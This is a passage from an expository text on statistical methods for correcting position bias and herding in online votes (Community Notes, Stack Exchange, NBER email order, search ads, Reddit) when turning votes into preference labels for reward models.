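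A simple classifier trained on the controlled pairs chose correctly on 65.6% of new pairs. Tan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted tweets, adding the author's follower count and the posting time as inputs. It distinguished popular tweets from unpopular ones with 98.8% accuracy, but its accuracy on new controlled pairs was only 55.3%. Almost everything it had learned was about who was tweeting and on what topic. A reward model that predicts raw popularity very well may also have learned little about which of two texts people would prefer.

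Even a perfectly controlled pair measures only what people did. Tweets that asked for a retweet, or just said "please", got more retweets. This is a real effect of wording, so a reward model trained on these pairs would learn to give such requests higher scores.

### Constants for raters

Votes also depend on the voter. Some people approve of nearly everything, and many approve of whatever suits their politics. A site that records who rated what can estimate constants for people as well as items. The best-known example is Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, in which users write short notes on misleading posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, give the model for the rating that user u gives note n:

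predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's constant. The values f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single axis of viewpoint, which the model infers from the ratings alone. If both values have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. Recommender systems use such products to show people what they will like, whereas Community Notes removes the product and treats i_n as the note's helpfulness.

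Suppose raters fall into two equal and opposite camps, left and right, and all are equally lenient:

| | Left-wing ratings | Right-wing ratings | Helpful overall | Average of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 81 of 90 helpful | 2 of 10 helpful | 83% | 55% |
| Note B | 35 of 50 helpful | 35 of 50 helpful | 70% | 70% |

Note A has the higher raw share because most of its raters came from the camp that likes it. The model's constants rank B higher, as the last column does. Using the constants removes much of the error that arises when mostly enthusiasts read a technical reply. But a note's constant describes its appeal at the neutral midpoint of the axis, which equals its average appeal across a population only if the population is balanced around that point.

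If a note attracts raters from only one camp, the data cannot separate helpfulness from viewpoint. Suppose the raters all have viewpoint f_u = 1 and rate the note 0.6 higher than their leniency predicts. Then the note's constant i_n and its viewpoint f_n must add up to about 0.6, but any split between them fits the ratings equally well. The model uses the split with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty is 0.15 × i_n² on the constant and 0.03 × f_n² on the viewpoint. That gives i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5, so five-sixths of the approval counts as partisanship. In the version Wojcik and colleagues describe, a note needed a constant of at least 0.40 to appear publicly, so this one would stay hidden. It would have passed if both camps had rated it 0.6 above expectation. The designers chose this caution because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. For a developer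 who wants labels, a low constant can therefore mean either a poor note or one-sided raters.

Wojcik and colleagues checked the results by showing notes to randomly chosen Twitter users in surveys. In December 2021, people who saw notes selected by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes selected by a simple supermajority of ratings, the figure was 22%. The team used that survey to choose among eight algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, people who saw notes were 26% less likely to agree, although the sample included notes that scored too low for publication.

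A rater's constant absorbs that person's stable habits, but not a decision to attack one particular note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that raters had judged helpful within about three hours. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked them to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. Nothing in the model's four terms would prevent a campaign from having this effect, though the timing does not prove that this one did.

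The model also omits what raters could see when they rated. The original system partly addressed copying by judging raters on their early ratings, made before a note had a public label. It dropped raters whose early ratings matched the model's provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar rule for note authors, this removed about half of all raters. Such a filter excludes careless raters, but also people who are often right when the consensus is wrong. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) object that the model gives all raters equal influence after accounting for ideology, and propose adding a term for each rater's quality.

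One axis may also be too few. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second in 2022 and it barely improved predictions, but they had only about 124,000 ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million. They found that a second axis reduced the error on unseen ratings by 6%, and a third by only 0.3%. They interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were also little divided on the second axis, but only 11.7% of the most divisive. Adding the axis would not by itself get the divisive notes published, since their constants are low in both versions of the model, and some may be less helpful. But a model with one axis records them as unappealing and doesn't show that a distinct group of people finds them useful.

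Andreou and Sirivianos also show that whether a note is published depends on getting enough ratings. X publishes 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but Greek notes typically get half as many ratings. Adjusting for the number of ratings raises the Greek figure to 11.7%.

Developers can rarely copy this method on other sites. X releases individual ratings, including negative ones, with a code for each rater. Public scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange are only sums, so developers can't tell which voters were lenient or which side they were on.

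## Changes, ties and cut-offs in ranking algorithms

An item usually moves up a page because people have started to like it. Its later votes may then come from the higher position or from the appeal that moved it there, and adding a constant for each item to the model does not separate the two effects. Researchers can separate them if the item moves for a reason unrelated to its quality. A natural experiment is a change of this kind that was not made for research but assigns visibility almost at random.

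Suppose that some accident puts one group of items in first place and another group in second, and that the average appeal is ā in both groups. In the position-based model, where θₖ is the chance that a visitor examines place k,

votes in first place / votes in second place = (θ₁ × ā) / (θ₂ × ā) = θ₁ / θ₂

Appeal cancels out, even though nobody has measured it, because the two groups have the same average appeal. Shuffling guarantees this in an experiment, but in a natural experiment the researcher has to argue for it from how the site works and then look for evidence against it.

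### Replies with equal scores

A site that sorts replies by score needs a second rule for breaking ties, which are common. *Are Comments on Stack Overflow Well Organized for Easy Retrieval by Developers* (2021) found that 87% of comments had a score of zero. Stack Overflow hides some comments. In 97.3% of the answers with hidden comments, it hid at least one possibly informative comment while showing another with the same score.

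Whether ties are useful depends on how the platform orders them. On Codidact, a network of question-and-answer communities, a user complained in *Randomize order of answers with same score* that tied answers seemed to appear in order of posting. If so, the upper answer is always the older one, and any advantage it has could be due to its age. Stack Exchange orders tied answers at random, but did not do so until August 2009, so Burghardt and colleagues dropped all earlier votes. They cite *Causal discovery in social media using quasi-experimental designs* (Oktay, Taylor and Jensen, 2010) for this change. That paper was an early attempt to draw causal conclusions from social media without running experiments.

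A switch from a fixed order to a random one is a natural experiment. Suppose a site has always listed the older of two tied answers first, and the older answer gets the next upvote in 60% of ties. After the site starts ordering ties at random, that share falls to 52%. The older answer's odds have dropped from 1.5 (60/40) to 1.08 (52/48), so being listed first multiplied its odds by about 1.4. The remaining 1.08 must come from something else about older answers, perhaps that people who answer quickly know the subject.

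This reasoning assumes that nothing else about tied answers changed at the same moment. If the order is now random, the upper and lower answers should have the same average length, age and author reputation, because all of these were fixed before the site drew the order. A clear difference would mean that the order is not random. When comparing votes for the upper and lower answers, only the next vote counts, since it usually ends the tie.

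Comparing the upper answer with the lower one also requires knowing which order each voter saw. If a site draws a new order for every visitor and does not publish it, only the site can make the comparison. The sorting rule may also change again. When Stack Exchange announced a new one in September 2021, one of the most popular replies asked for the accepted answer to come first among ties. That would be sensible for readers, but the order of tied answers would then depend on the asker's opinion of them.

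### The first paper in the email

The order of a list can be arbitrary even without ties. Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until September 2015 it listed the papers by number, and staff numbered each paper when they had finished routine checks on it. The employee who compiled the list reported that no author had ever asked about a paper's place on it.

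In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) used this order to measure the effect of being listed first. They compared papers within the same week, so that a busy week or a holiday could not distort the result, and controlled for the field, the number of authors and the authors' record. Their data on views and downloads covered 2,110 papers from 104 weekly emails, typically about 20 per email.

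They report that the first paper got 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations. These figures are differences in logarithms, which understate large percentage increases. The actual increases are about 39%, 34% and 31%. The last paper in the list also got about 11% more views and 18% more downloads than its neighbours, so attention did not simply decline down the page.

To test whether the order was arbitrary, Feenberg and colleagues checked which features of a paper predicted its place. Neither the number of authors nor having a highly cited author predicted it, but the delay between submission and announcement did. Each extra day moved a paper up by almost one place on average, because delayed papers were nearer the front of the queue when the NBER listed them. Delay was unrelated to citations, which suggests that delayed papers were no better or worse than others, and the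 researchers controlled for it anyway. In response to the result, the NBER started randomising the order of each email.

The effect on citations was nearly as large as the effect on views. This suggests that the extra readers were about as likely as other readers to cite the paper, which is what we would expect if position affected only whether people looked at it. But the citation estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 69%, so quite different explanations are also possible.

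A paper's place in an email could reverse a citation-based label of the kind in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, even though citing a paper takes far more effort than upvoting it. If first place adds 31% to a paper's citations, a paper that would have had 13 ends up with 17 and overtakes one with 15 that appeared further down the list.

### When a site changes its rules

Stack Overflow stopped pinning accepted answers to the top on 8 September 2021. The randomised test it ran beforehand is better evidence about the effect of position than the change is, but the test covered only one site and its published figures measure copying. The change affected every later vote, so anyone with dated votes and a record of the scores can study it.

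The relevant answers are those that the asker had accepted but other answers had outscored. They lost first place on that day, while their text, checkmark and score stayed the same. Comparing their votes before and after would mislead, because answers tend to get fewer votes as they age and traffic varies with the season. Accepted answers that also had the highest score were first under both rules, so they are a natural comparison group to show how votes would have changed without the new rule.

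Suppose that the outscored answers received 1,000 votes in the month before the change and 600 in the month after, and that the comparison group went from 2,000 to 1,800:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and outscored (lost first place) | 1,000 | 600 | −40% |
| Accepted and highest-scored (kept first place) | 2,000 | 1,800 | −10% |

Without the new rule, the outscored answers would have received about 900 votes. They received 600, so losing the pin reduced their votes by a third, not 40%.

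The calculation assumes that votes for the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. A researcher can test this by repeating the calculation with an earlier date in place of the real one, which should show no effect. The sample should include only questions whose answers were accepted before September 2021, because askers may accept different answers once acceptance no longer affects an answer's position. Stack Overflow also saves the sort order a user picks, so the new default did not reach everyone, and the estimate will be smaller than the effect on users who saw it.

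Other sites in the network provide a second comparison. After some of them objected, Stack Exchange kept the pin as the default and removed it only where a community asked. Mathematics, Physics and Ask Ubuntu removed it, while Super User, Code Review and Puzzling kept it. Staff began removing it three weeks after Stack Overflow's change, so a real effect should also appear three weeks later on the sites that lost the pin. However, sites that voted to remove the pin may differ from those that kept it. Some polls were close, and one user remarked that perhaps 30 people had voted on sites with tens of thousands of users. Sites on either side of a close poll are probably similar, but there are too few of them for a precise estimate.

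Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues found that acceptance attracts votes, but in their period an accepted answer got both a checkmark and the top place. On sites that no longer pin accepted answers, it gets only the checkmark, so repeating the study there would show how much of the effect remains. A developer who trains on Stack Exchange votes from many sites and years is combining votes cast with and without the pin.

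### Cut-offs in a ranking score

Most ranking systems order items by a continuous score, so a tiny difference in score can move an item by a whole place. Regression discontinuity uses this by comparing items just above and just below a cut-off that changes their treatment, assuming that such items are otherwise alike.

Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, applied the design to advertisements beside Google's search results. Google ranked advertisers by AdRank, a score that depended on their bid and on Google's rating of the ad, which reflected how many clicks Google expected. Ads therefore ranked high partly because people clicked on them, so simply comparing clicks across positions mixes the effect of position on clicks with the effect of clicks on position.

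The difference between the AdRanks of two advertisers in neighbouring places decides their order, and the cut-off is zero. An advertiser with an AdRank of 10.01 appears above a rival with 10.00, and one with 9.99 appears below. The researchers compare clicks on either side of zero, using only small differences. *Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising* (Kalyanam and Narayanan, 2013), a patent application for the technique, suggests a band of 1% to 10% of a standard deviation.

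Advertisers cannot normally use this method because they see only their own AdRank. Narayanan and Kalyanam could use it because they had data from four retailers that had competed before one of them bought the rest. The usual secrecy also supports the method's main assumption, because the retailers could not see a rival's AdRank and so could not bid just enough to land above it. Firms that did so might differ from those that did not.

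Zimmerman (2015), in *Sridhar Narayanan*, an article from Stanford's business school, gives the results for individual places:

| Comparison | Extra clicks in the higher place |
|---|---|
| Top ad against the one beneath it | about 20% |
| Second against third | none |
| Third against fourth | 10.7% |
| Fifth against sixth | 16.7% |
| Sixth against seventh | 19.5% |
| Seventh against eighth | none |

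The page layout makes the pattern irregular. The third ad in the right-hand column sat beside the first ordinary search result, where people were already looking, and the fifth was the first ad users saw after scrolling. As with the last paper in the NBER email, a curve that falls smoothly with position would not capture these effects.

The true effects were sometimes only a third or a quarter of what a simple comparison suggested. The patent application described a similar pattern across places but reported the opposite error, in which simple comparisons made position look less important than it was. These conflicting results are a reason to be cautious about the size of the bias in any one dataset, and even its direction is hard to guess in advance.

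Narayanan and Kalyanam also found that position mattered more for small advertisers and for those that consumers had little experience with. It mattered less when people searched for a specific brand or product. Goldman and Rao (2015), in *Experiments as Instruments*, also question whether moving up multiplies every ad's clicks by the same factor. If forum readers behave the same way, a high position helps an unknown author more than a famous one, and a single correction would be too weak for the unknown author and too strong for the famous one.

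The two standard tests for the design are to vary the width of the band and see whether the estimate stays similar, and to check that traits which position cannot affect, such as an item's age, do not jump at the cut-off.

The design has three problems on a forum sorted by votes. Scores are whole numbers, so replies that aren't tied differ by at least one vote. Replies with scores of 41 and 40 are nearly the same, but replies with scores of 1 and 0 may not be, since somebody liked one and perhaps nobody liked the other. Scores are also public, so a supporter who sees that a reply is one vote short can supply the vote, whereas the advertisers could not aim so precisely. Finally, the higher-placed reply also displays the higher score, so the jump combines the effects of position and displayed score. Comparing tied replies shown in random order avoids all three problems, so it is the better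 choice where such ties exist.

### Several rankings at once

Large sites often test new versions of their ranking programs against old ones and replace the programs often, so the same item may appear third under one version and first under another. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) shows how to recover the effect of position from records that a site already has, using a method called intervention harvesting.

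A site starts with logs from at least two rankers, the programs that order search results. For every query in the logs, it works out where each ranker would have placed each result, even if that ranker did not handle the query. It then picks two places, such as first and second, and keeps only the results that one ranker would put first and another second. The ranker that happened to handle the query determined which of the two places such a result got. The method works even if no query occurs twice.

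The site then compares clicks in the two places, but a raw comparison can still be wrong when one ranker handled more queries than the other. Suppose that an old ranker handled 3,000 queries and a new one handled 1,000. For half of the queries, the old ranker puts a certain result first and the new one puts it second. For the other half it is the reverse. The old ranker is the better of the two, so the results it puts first are more often relevant:

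| | Times shown first | Clicks there | Times shown second | Clicks there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results the old ranker puts first | 1,500 | 900 | 500 | 150 |
| Results the new ranker puts first | 500 | 100 | 1,500 | 150 |

In each row, the click rate is twice as high in first place as in second (60% against 30%, and 20% against 10%), so the effect of position is a factor of 2. But total clicks differ by a factor of 3.3 (1,000 in first place against 300 in second), because the better results were in first place more often.

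The remedy is to divide each click by the number of queries handled by the ranker that put the result in that place. If several rankers would have put it in the same place, their query counts are added. First place then gets 900/3,000 + 100/1,000 = 0.4 and second place gets 150/1,000 + 150/3,000 = 0.2, which gives the correct ratio of 2.

The last step combines many such pairs of places. A site may have few results that moved between first and tenth place but many that moved by one or two, and it can multiply the ratios along a chain of small moves if the moves connect all the places. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to fit all pairs together. Their estimator, AllPairs, assumes that the click rate at place k, among results that could have appeared at k or k′, is

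pₖ × r(k, k′)

where pₖ is the examination probability (θₖ above) and r(k, k′) is the average relevance of those results. It looks for the values that best explain the weighted clicks and non-clicks, then keeps the p's and discards the r's. In simulations, the chain of neighbouring places needed at least ten times as much data to be equally accurate.

The method works only if the choice of ranker does not depend on the query or on what the user wants. A randomised test of two rankers meets this condition by design. If a site used the rankers one after another, the mix of queries and users must have stayed about the same. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018), which extends the method to position effects that vary with the situation, makes the same assumption. A site can test this assumption by comparing the queries and users that each ranker received.

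Agarwal and colleagues also tested the whole method against deliberate swaps. On an arXiv search engine, they divided about 53,000 queries between a swap experiment and ordinary use of three rankers. The harvested estimates mostly fell within the swap experiment's margin of error and had a narrower margin themselves. On Google Drive, two rankers gave the same top five results for three-quarters of 877,689 queries, which left much less data for the estimates. They were still close to those from swaps, whereas raw click rates were far off. The arXiv test is the cleaner comparison because the Google swaps came from a different period and a different ranker.

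Forums such as Stack Exchange also show answers in different orders, but readers choose whether to sort by votes, recent activity or age. People who ask for the oldest answers first may have different tastes from those who accept the default, in which case the condition fails. It would hold if the site assigned the default order at random, as Stack Overflow did in its test, but an outsider would need the site's logs to use that assignment.

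### Reddit's popular feed

Outsiders who lack logs and don't know the ranking formula can compare items that look alike. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this for r/popular, a feed of active posts from across Reddit that everyone sees in the same order. The researchers recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes for about 11 months and analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts.

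The researchers wanted to know whether moving up the feed brings a post more comments. Posts often move up because they are attracting attention, so the researchers used matching to compare posts that moved up with posts that were about as likely to move up but did not. A model used each post's age, title, rank, time at that rank and comments to estimate this likelihood. Posts that rose at least one rank received comments at an 8.0% higher rate over about the next two minutes (95% interval 5.8% to 10.4%). For posts that rose at least five ranks, the rate was 10.2% higher (7.1% to 13.1%).

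Matching removes only differences in the variables that go into the model, and the listed variables do not include the post's score or its recent votes, which probably both matter. In the study's regressions, doubling the recent votes was associated with 14.8% higher odds of moving up and 13.5% more ordinary comments (those neither toxic nor removed). Some of the 8% may therefore have occurred because the posts were already gaining popularity. The small difference between one rank and five is consistent with this, but it could also mean that a few ranks matter little to readers.

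Among posts that were otherwise alike, those with twice the score had about half the odds of staying near the top, and they were also less likely to move up. The higher-scoring posts may have been past their peak. The regression compares posts of the same age with the same number of recent votes, so a post with twice the score must have earned most of its extra votes earlier. Reddit is unlikely to penalise posts for being liked. Chan and colleagues suspect that score is correlated with something they did not measure, and they take the result as a hint that their model is incomplete. They mention competition from neighbouring posts as one possible omission and say they cannot claim "true causality".

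Comment rates fell fairly steadily from the second rank to the 80th and then dropped sharply. This result comes from a regression, not from a comparison of posts on either side of a cut-off. For a regression discontinuity, a researcher would need the score Reddit uses to order the feed to identify posts that only just reached 80th place, but Reddit does not publish the formula.

### From a position effect to a label

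Each of these methods estimates how much visibility matters near the change it uses. The estimates from ties apply mostly to low-scoring replies, those from the unpinning to accepted answers that others had outscored, and those from the AdRank cut-off to advertisers with nearly equal scores. None of the methods shows which of two replies is better. To judge that, a developer has to use the position effect to work out how much attention each reply received, and then divide its votes by that amount.

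Suppose that a thread has 1,000 visitors. Reply A is in first place for 900 of them and in second place for the other 100, and reply B is the reverse. A gets 95 votes and B gets 66. If second place receives a share s of the attention of first place, A's attention is 900 + 100s and B's is 100 + 900s. The answer depends on where s comes from:

| Source of s | s | Votes per unit of attention, A | Votes per unit of attention, B | Better reply |
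|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in Stack Overflow's test | 0.565 | 9.9% | 10.8% | B |
| Views of papers in the NBER email | 0.72 | 9.8% | 8.8% | A |

Both values come from credible designs but give opposite labels, so a developer cannot safely borrow a position effect from another site or another kind of behaviour. The calculation also needs a history of each reply's positions and the number of visitors during that time, which public vote records seldom include. The calculation does not remove the effect of herding from the result.

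In web search, *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* trained rankers on clicks weighted to correct for position, and Agarwal and colleagues later designed their estimates for this use. Nobody seems to have published a reward model trained on forum votes corrected with a position effect estimated from a tie, a rule change, a cut-off or a set of competing rankers.

Ties in random order might make the correction unnecessary. While two answers are tied, each is equally likely to be on top and both display the same score. If their appeals are a_A and a_B, the chance that the next upvote goes to A instead of B is

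a_A / (a_A + a_B) = σ(log a_A − log a_B)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of appeal as the reward. A developer could therefore use the next upvote after each tie as a label, without knowing how strong position bias is. If the site keeps the same random order for all visitors to a question, position adds noise to the labels but still does not favour better or worse answers.

Ties should be common, because scores mostly change by one vote at a time, so an answer normally draws level with another before overtaking it. The developer would have to know which vote came next and leave out pages with a pinned answer. Author reputation and voters' tastes would still affect the labels. Each label would also rest on a single vote, so this method would need many more pairs than a method that uses final scores.

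## Instrumental variables for votes on Stack Exchange

Studying ties and rule changes often requires records that only the site has. A researcher with only public votes can instead look for an instrument, which is a variable that affects the supposed cause and influences the outcome only through that cause.

Reply speed might serve as an instrument for estimating how early votes affect later ones. Suppose that answers posted within an hour of the question average 6 votes on the first day and 12 afterwards, while slower answers average 1 and 10. If fast answers get more later votes only because they have more early ones, then 5 extra early votes led to 2 extra later votes, or 0.4 per early vote. Comparing answers with many early votes to those with few would overestimate this effect, because good answers collect more votes in both periods. Comparing fast answers with slow ones avoids this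 error if the two groups are equally good.

### Three conditions and two regressions

Himel Dev, Karrie Karahalios and Hari Sundaram applied this method to votes in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*. They explain its conditions with a classic problem from economics, the effect of education on earnings. Able people tend to study longer and would probably earn more anyway, so economists have used living near a college as an instrument for education. It has to meet three conditions:

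- Relevance: the instrument is correlated with the cause. People who live near a college are more likely to attend one.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the cause. Living near a college must not raise earnings in another way, for example because the college employs local people.
- Exchangeability: the instrument and the outcome have no common cause. This fails if rich families tend to live near colleges and also help their children into better jobs.

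Data can confirm only the first condition. Researchers have to argue for the other two from what they know about how the data arose.

The usual calculation is two-stage least squares, which consists of two ordinary regressions:

1. Predict the cause from the instrument and any control variables. In the example, the prediction is 6 early votes for every fast answer and 1 for every slow one.
2. Regress the outcome on these predictions and the same controls. Later votes rise from 10 to 12 as predicted early votes rise from 1 to 6, which gives a slope of 0.4 again.

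The predictions leave out all differences in early votes between equally fast answers, including those due to quality. The method can handle several causes at once if it has at least as many instruments as causes.

### The data and the reputation model

Dev and colleagues used the public Stack Exchange archive of September 2017. They chose one site each from culture, technology and science, and left out Stack Overflow because it was much larger than the other sites.

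| Site | Users | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 169,037 | 87,679 | 210,338 |
| Super User | 547,175 | 356,866 | 529,214 |
| Mathematics | 356,699 | 822,059 | 1,160,697 |

Their first model estimates reputation bias. The outcome is an answer's score, and the cause is the author's standing just before posting it, measured by reputation points or the number of gold, silver or bronze badges. The confounder is ability, since able authors earn more reputation and write better answers.

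The researchers' instruments were five measures of how popular the author's previously answered questions were: their total views, favourites, votes, comments and answers. An answer to a busy question gets more votes than an equally good answer to a quiet one, so some authors gain reputation partly by luck. The researchers rejected the author's number of posts and time on the site as instruments because practice may improve an author's answers. They controlled for the popularity of the current question so that authors who always answer busy questions would not distort the result.

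### Splitting the votes in time

The second model estimates the effects of early votes and position together. For each question, the researchers defined an initial period that ended when the answers had received a fixed share of their total votes, between 5% and 30%. The causes are an answer's score and rank at the end of that period, and the outcome is its net votes afterward.

In the paper's example, three answers receive 30 votes in total, and the initial period covers the first 30% of them, or nine votes. The answers then have scores of 4, −1 and 0, ranking them first, third and second. Over the remaining 21 votes, their scores change by +6, −1 and +2. The researchers also tried ending the initial period at the end of the day the question was posted.

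The instruments are the time between question and answer, and the answer's place in the order of arrival. Early answers have longer to collect votes in the initial period. The researchers argue that being second to answer, for example, should affect later votes only through the votes and rank the answer has already gained. They rejected the hour and day of posting because these may affect later votes directly, and early activity on the question because a popular question attracts votes in both periods.

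### What the instruments changed

The table shows the coefficients from ordinary regression, then those from instrumental variables. The gold badge coefficients use all five instruments and the controls, and the coefficients for early votes and position use an initial period of 5%.

| | English | Mathematics | Super User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold badges | 0.195 → 0.382 | 0.113 → 0.179 | 0.152 → 0.337 |
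| Early votes | 0.803 → 0.442 | 0.802 → 0.359 | 1.814 → 0.800 |
| Early position | 0.215 → 0.401 | 0.470 → 0.483 | 0.842 → 1.209 |

Ordinary regression thus understated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated the effect of position by a factor of 1.9 on English, but the two methods almost agree on Mathematics. The reputation model uses logarithms, so its gold-badge estimates have to be converted into scores. A first gold badge would raise an English answer's score from 3 to about 3.6 by the ordinary regression estimate and 4.2 by the instrumental-variable estimate.

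The correction lowers the estimated effect of early votes, as expected, since quality raises both early and later votes. If able authors have more gold badges and write better answers, the correction should also lower the estimated effect of badges, but that estimate nearly doubled on English and more than doubled on Super User. Studies of education have the same puzzle, with instruments typically giving estimates 20% to 40% higher than ordinary regression. The instrument for badges may still be valid if, for example, badges are a crude measure of the standing that voters perceive, but an invalid instrument could also produce this result.

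The direction of the position effect is also unclear. In the paper's example, the top position is numbered 1, so a positive coefficient would mean answers lower on the page gain more votes later. The researchers instead interpret a positive coefficient as an advantage for answers at the top. They may have reversed the scale before running the regression, but the paper does not mention this.

### Is past popularity really luck?

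The reputation instruments are totals over all the questions an author has answered, so they grow with every answer. An author with 500 answers will usually have more total views than one with five, regardless of luck. The researchers rejected the number of answers as an instrument because practice may improve ability, but the totals also depend on that number. Average views per question would have been better.

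Even an average would not be pure luck, because skilled authors may recognise which questions will interest many people, and an excellent answer can attract visitors to a question. Controlling for the current question's popularity addresses neither problem.

Each measure of reputation also has its own regression, although a popular past question earns its author both points and badges. When gold badges are the only measure of reputation in the model, their coefficient includes any effect of the points and the other badges. Any such effect violates the exclusion condition, even if past popularity is entirely luck.

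It also undermines the comparison between badges and points. On the English site, with past views as the only instrument and no controls, the coefficient is 0.089 for reputation points and 0.712 for gold badges. Each coefficient is the relation between past views and votes divided by the relation between past views and that measure of reputation. The numerator is the same for both, so the gold-badge coefficient is eight times as large only because gold badges rise an eighth as much with past views, on the logarithmic scale. This difference could arise even if voters ignored badges, so it does not establish the researchers' suggestion that voters find badges more prestigious than points.

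*Modeling the Successes and Failures of Content-Based Platforms* (Dev, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives the estimates from each of the five instruments alone. For gold badges on English, without controls, they range from 0.447 with past comments to 0.712 with past views, each with a margin of about 0.01. If all five instruments were valid and badges had the same effect for every author, the estimates would differ only by chance. The effect may vary, with each instrument reflecting a different mix of authors, or some of the instruments may be invalid. All five together give 0.338, which is lower than any single-instrument estimate. This can happen when instruments are correlated and the first regression gives some of them negative weights. Ordinary regression understates the effect on this one site by a factor of 1.8 if judged against the estimate from all five instruments,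 or 3.9 if judged against the estimate from past views alone.

### Is a fast answer otherwise like a slow one?

A more familiar weakness of the joint model is that answer speed is linked to quality. Authors who answer quickly may be experts or may be rushing, and those who answer later can improve on existing answers.

Dev and colleagues acknowledge that expertise may affect both how quickly someone answers and the votes the answer later receives, so they control for the reputation that authors have earned from their answers. They concede that reputation is not a measure of expertise and argue only that controlling for it reduces the bias. This control does not account for differences between a careful answer and a hasty one by the same author. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Votes as Social Judgement* (2020), the team's plain-language account, omits the concession and describes the speed of an answer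 as unrelated to its quality.

There are at least three other ways in which arrival time could affect later votes:

- An answer may arrive after the initial period has ended. If a question's answers get 20 votes in total, 5% is a single vote, which may come before anyone has posted a second answer. That second answer then starts with no early votes and has less time to collect later ones. The paper does not mention excluding such cases.
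- A fifth answer can exist only on a question with at least five answers, and such questions tend to be popular. Order of arrival therefore carries information about the question's popularity, which is the reason the researchers gave for rejecting early activity as an instrument. The joint model does not control for it.
- Askers may tend to accept early answers. All three sites pinned accepted answers to the top at the time, but the model ranks answers only by votes. It would attribute the effect of the checkmark and the pin to early votes and the rank they produced.

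The data cannot show how much these problems matter. The two instruments give two equations for the model's two unknown effects, and these equations almost always have an exact solution, even if the instruments are invalid. The kind of disagreement found for gold badges therefore cannot appear here. A third instrument would allow a check, but not a conclusive one, because three instruments with similar faults could be consistent with the same wrong answer.

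The model also assumes that all later voters see the same early score and that answers keep their rank after the initial period. Both keep changing, so it is hard to tell which bias a coefficient measures. Liu and colleagues object that the method cannot separate social influence from the effect of position. The joint model does estimate each effect separately, but both instruments measure how early an answer came, so the separation depends on subtle differences between the instruments.

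### Subtracting the bias from the votes

Dev and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such estimates to correct scores after the fact, but they do not try it. For a preference label, the simplest version would be

corrected later votes = later votes − b × early votes

where b is the number of later votes that each early vote brings. Suppose that answer A has 10 early votes and 20 later ones, and that answer B has 2 and 17. Using b = 0.4 from the example at the start, A falls to 16 and B to 16.2, so the label changes from A to B.

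Now suppose that fast answers are in fact slightly better than slow ones, and that this accounts for half a vote of their two-vote lead in the later period. Only 1.5 later votes then come from the 5 extra early ones, so the true value of b is 0.3 and A is the better answer after all:

| Value of b | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 20 | 17 | A |
| 0.3 (true effect) | 17 | 16.4 | A |
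| 0.4 (estimate from the faulty instrument) | 16 | 16.2 | B |
| 0.8 (about the figure from ordinary regression on English) | 12 | 15.4 | B |

The error in b is the instrument's direct effect on later votes divided by its effect on early votes (0.5/5 = 0.1). A weaker instrument makes the error larger. If fast answers had gained only one extra early vote instead of five, the same direct effect of half a vote would have made b too high by 0.5. More data would not reduce this error, and it would count against answers with many early votes in every pair.

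B overtakes A when b exceeds 0.375, which is A's lead in later votes divided by its lead in early votes (3/8). If the published coefficients apply to plain vote counts, which the paper does not make clear for this model, the Mathematics estimate of 0.359 puts A ahead and the English estimate of 0.442 puts B ahead. The English estimate has a margin of 0.087, so its range includes values that would put either answer ahead. A developer could keep only the pairs whose label stays the same for every plausible b, but would then train on an unrepresentative selection, as with the later-but-higher rule. A full correction would also subtract a term for position, but the developer would first have to establish the direction of the published position coefficient.

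### Later work

No independent team seems to have replicated the study, although its code and data are public. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020) cites it as evidence that ranking can bias what crowds choose, but citing the study does not test its instruments.

Liu and colleagues did without instruments. They reconstructed what each Stack Exchange voter would have seen and modelled the votes one by one:

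P(vote is positive) = σ(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D))

Here q is the answer's quality, R summarises the earlier votes on display, L is the answer's relative length, and D is its rank, with 1 at the top. The fitted model estimates how people would vote on each answer if rank and earlier votes did not depend on the answer. For example, suppose two answers receive three upvotes each in the same sequence, one always in first place and the other always in second. The model gives the answer in second place the higher quality, because upvotes are harder to get lower down.

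This replaces the exclusion condition with the assumption that an answer's length is the only confounder, which the data also cannot confirm. The archive contains only votes cast, so the model explains whether a vote is positive, not how many readers saw the answer without voting.

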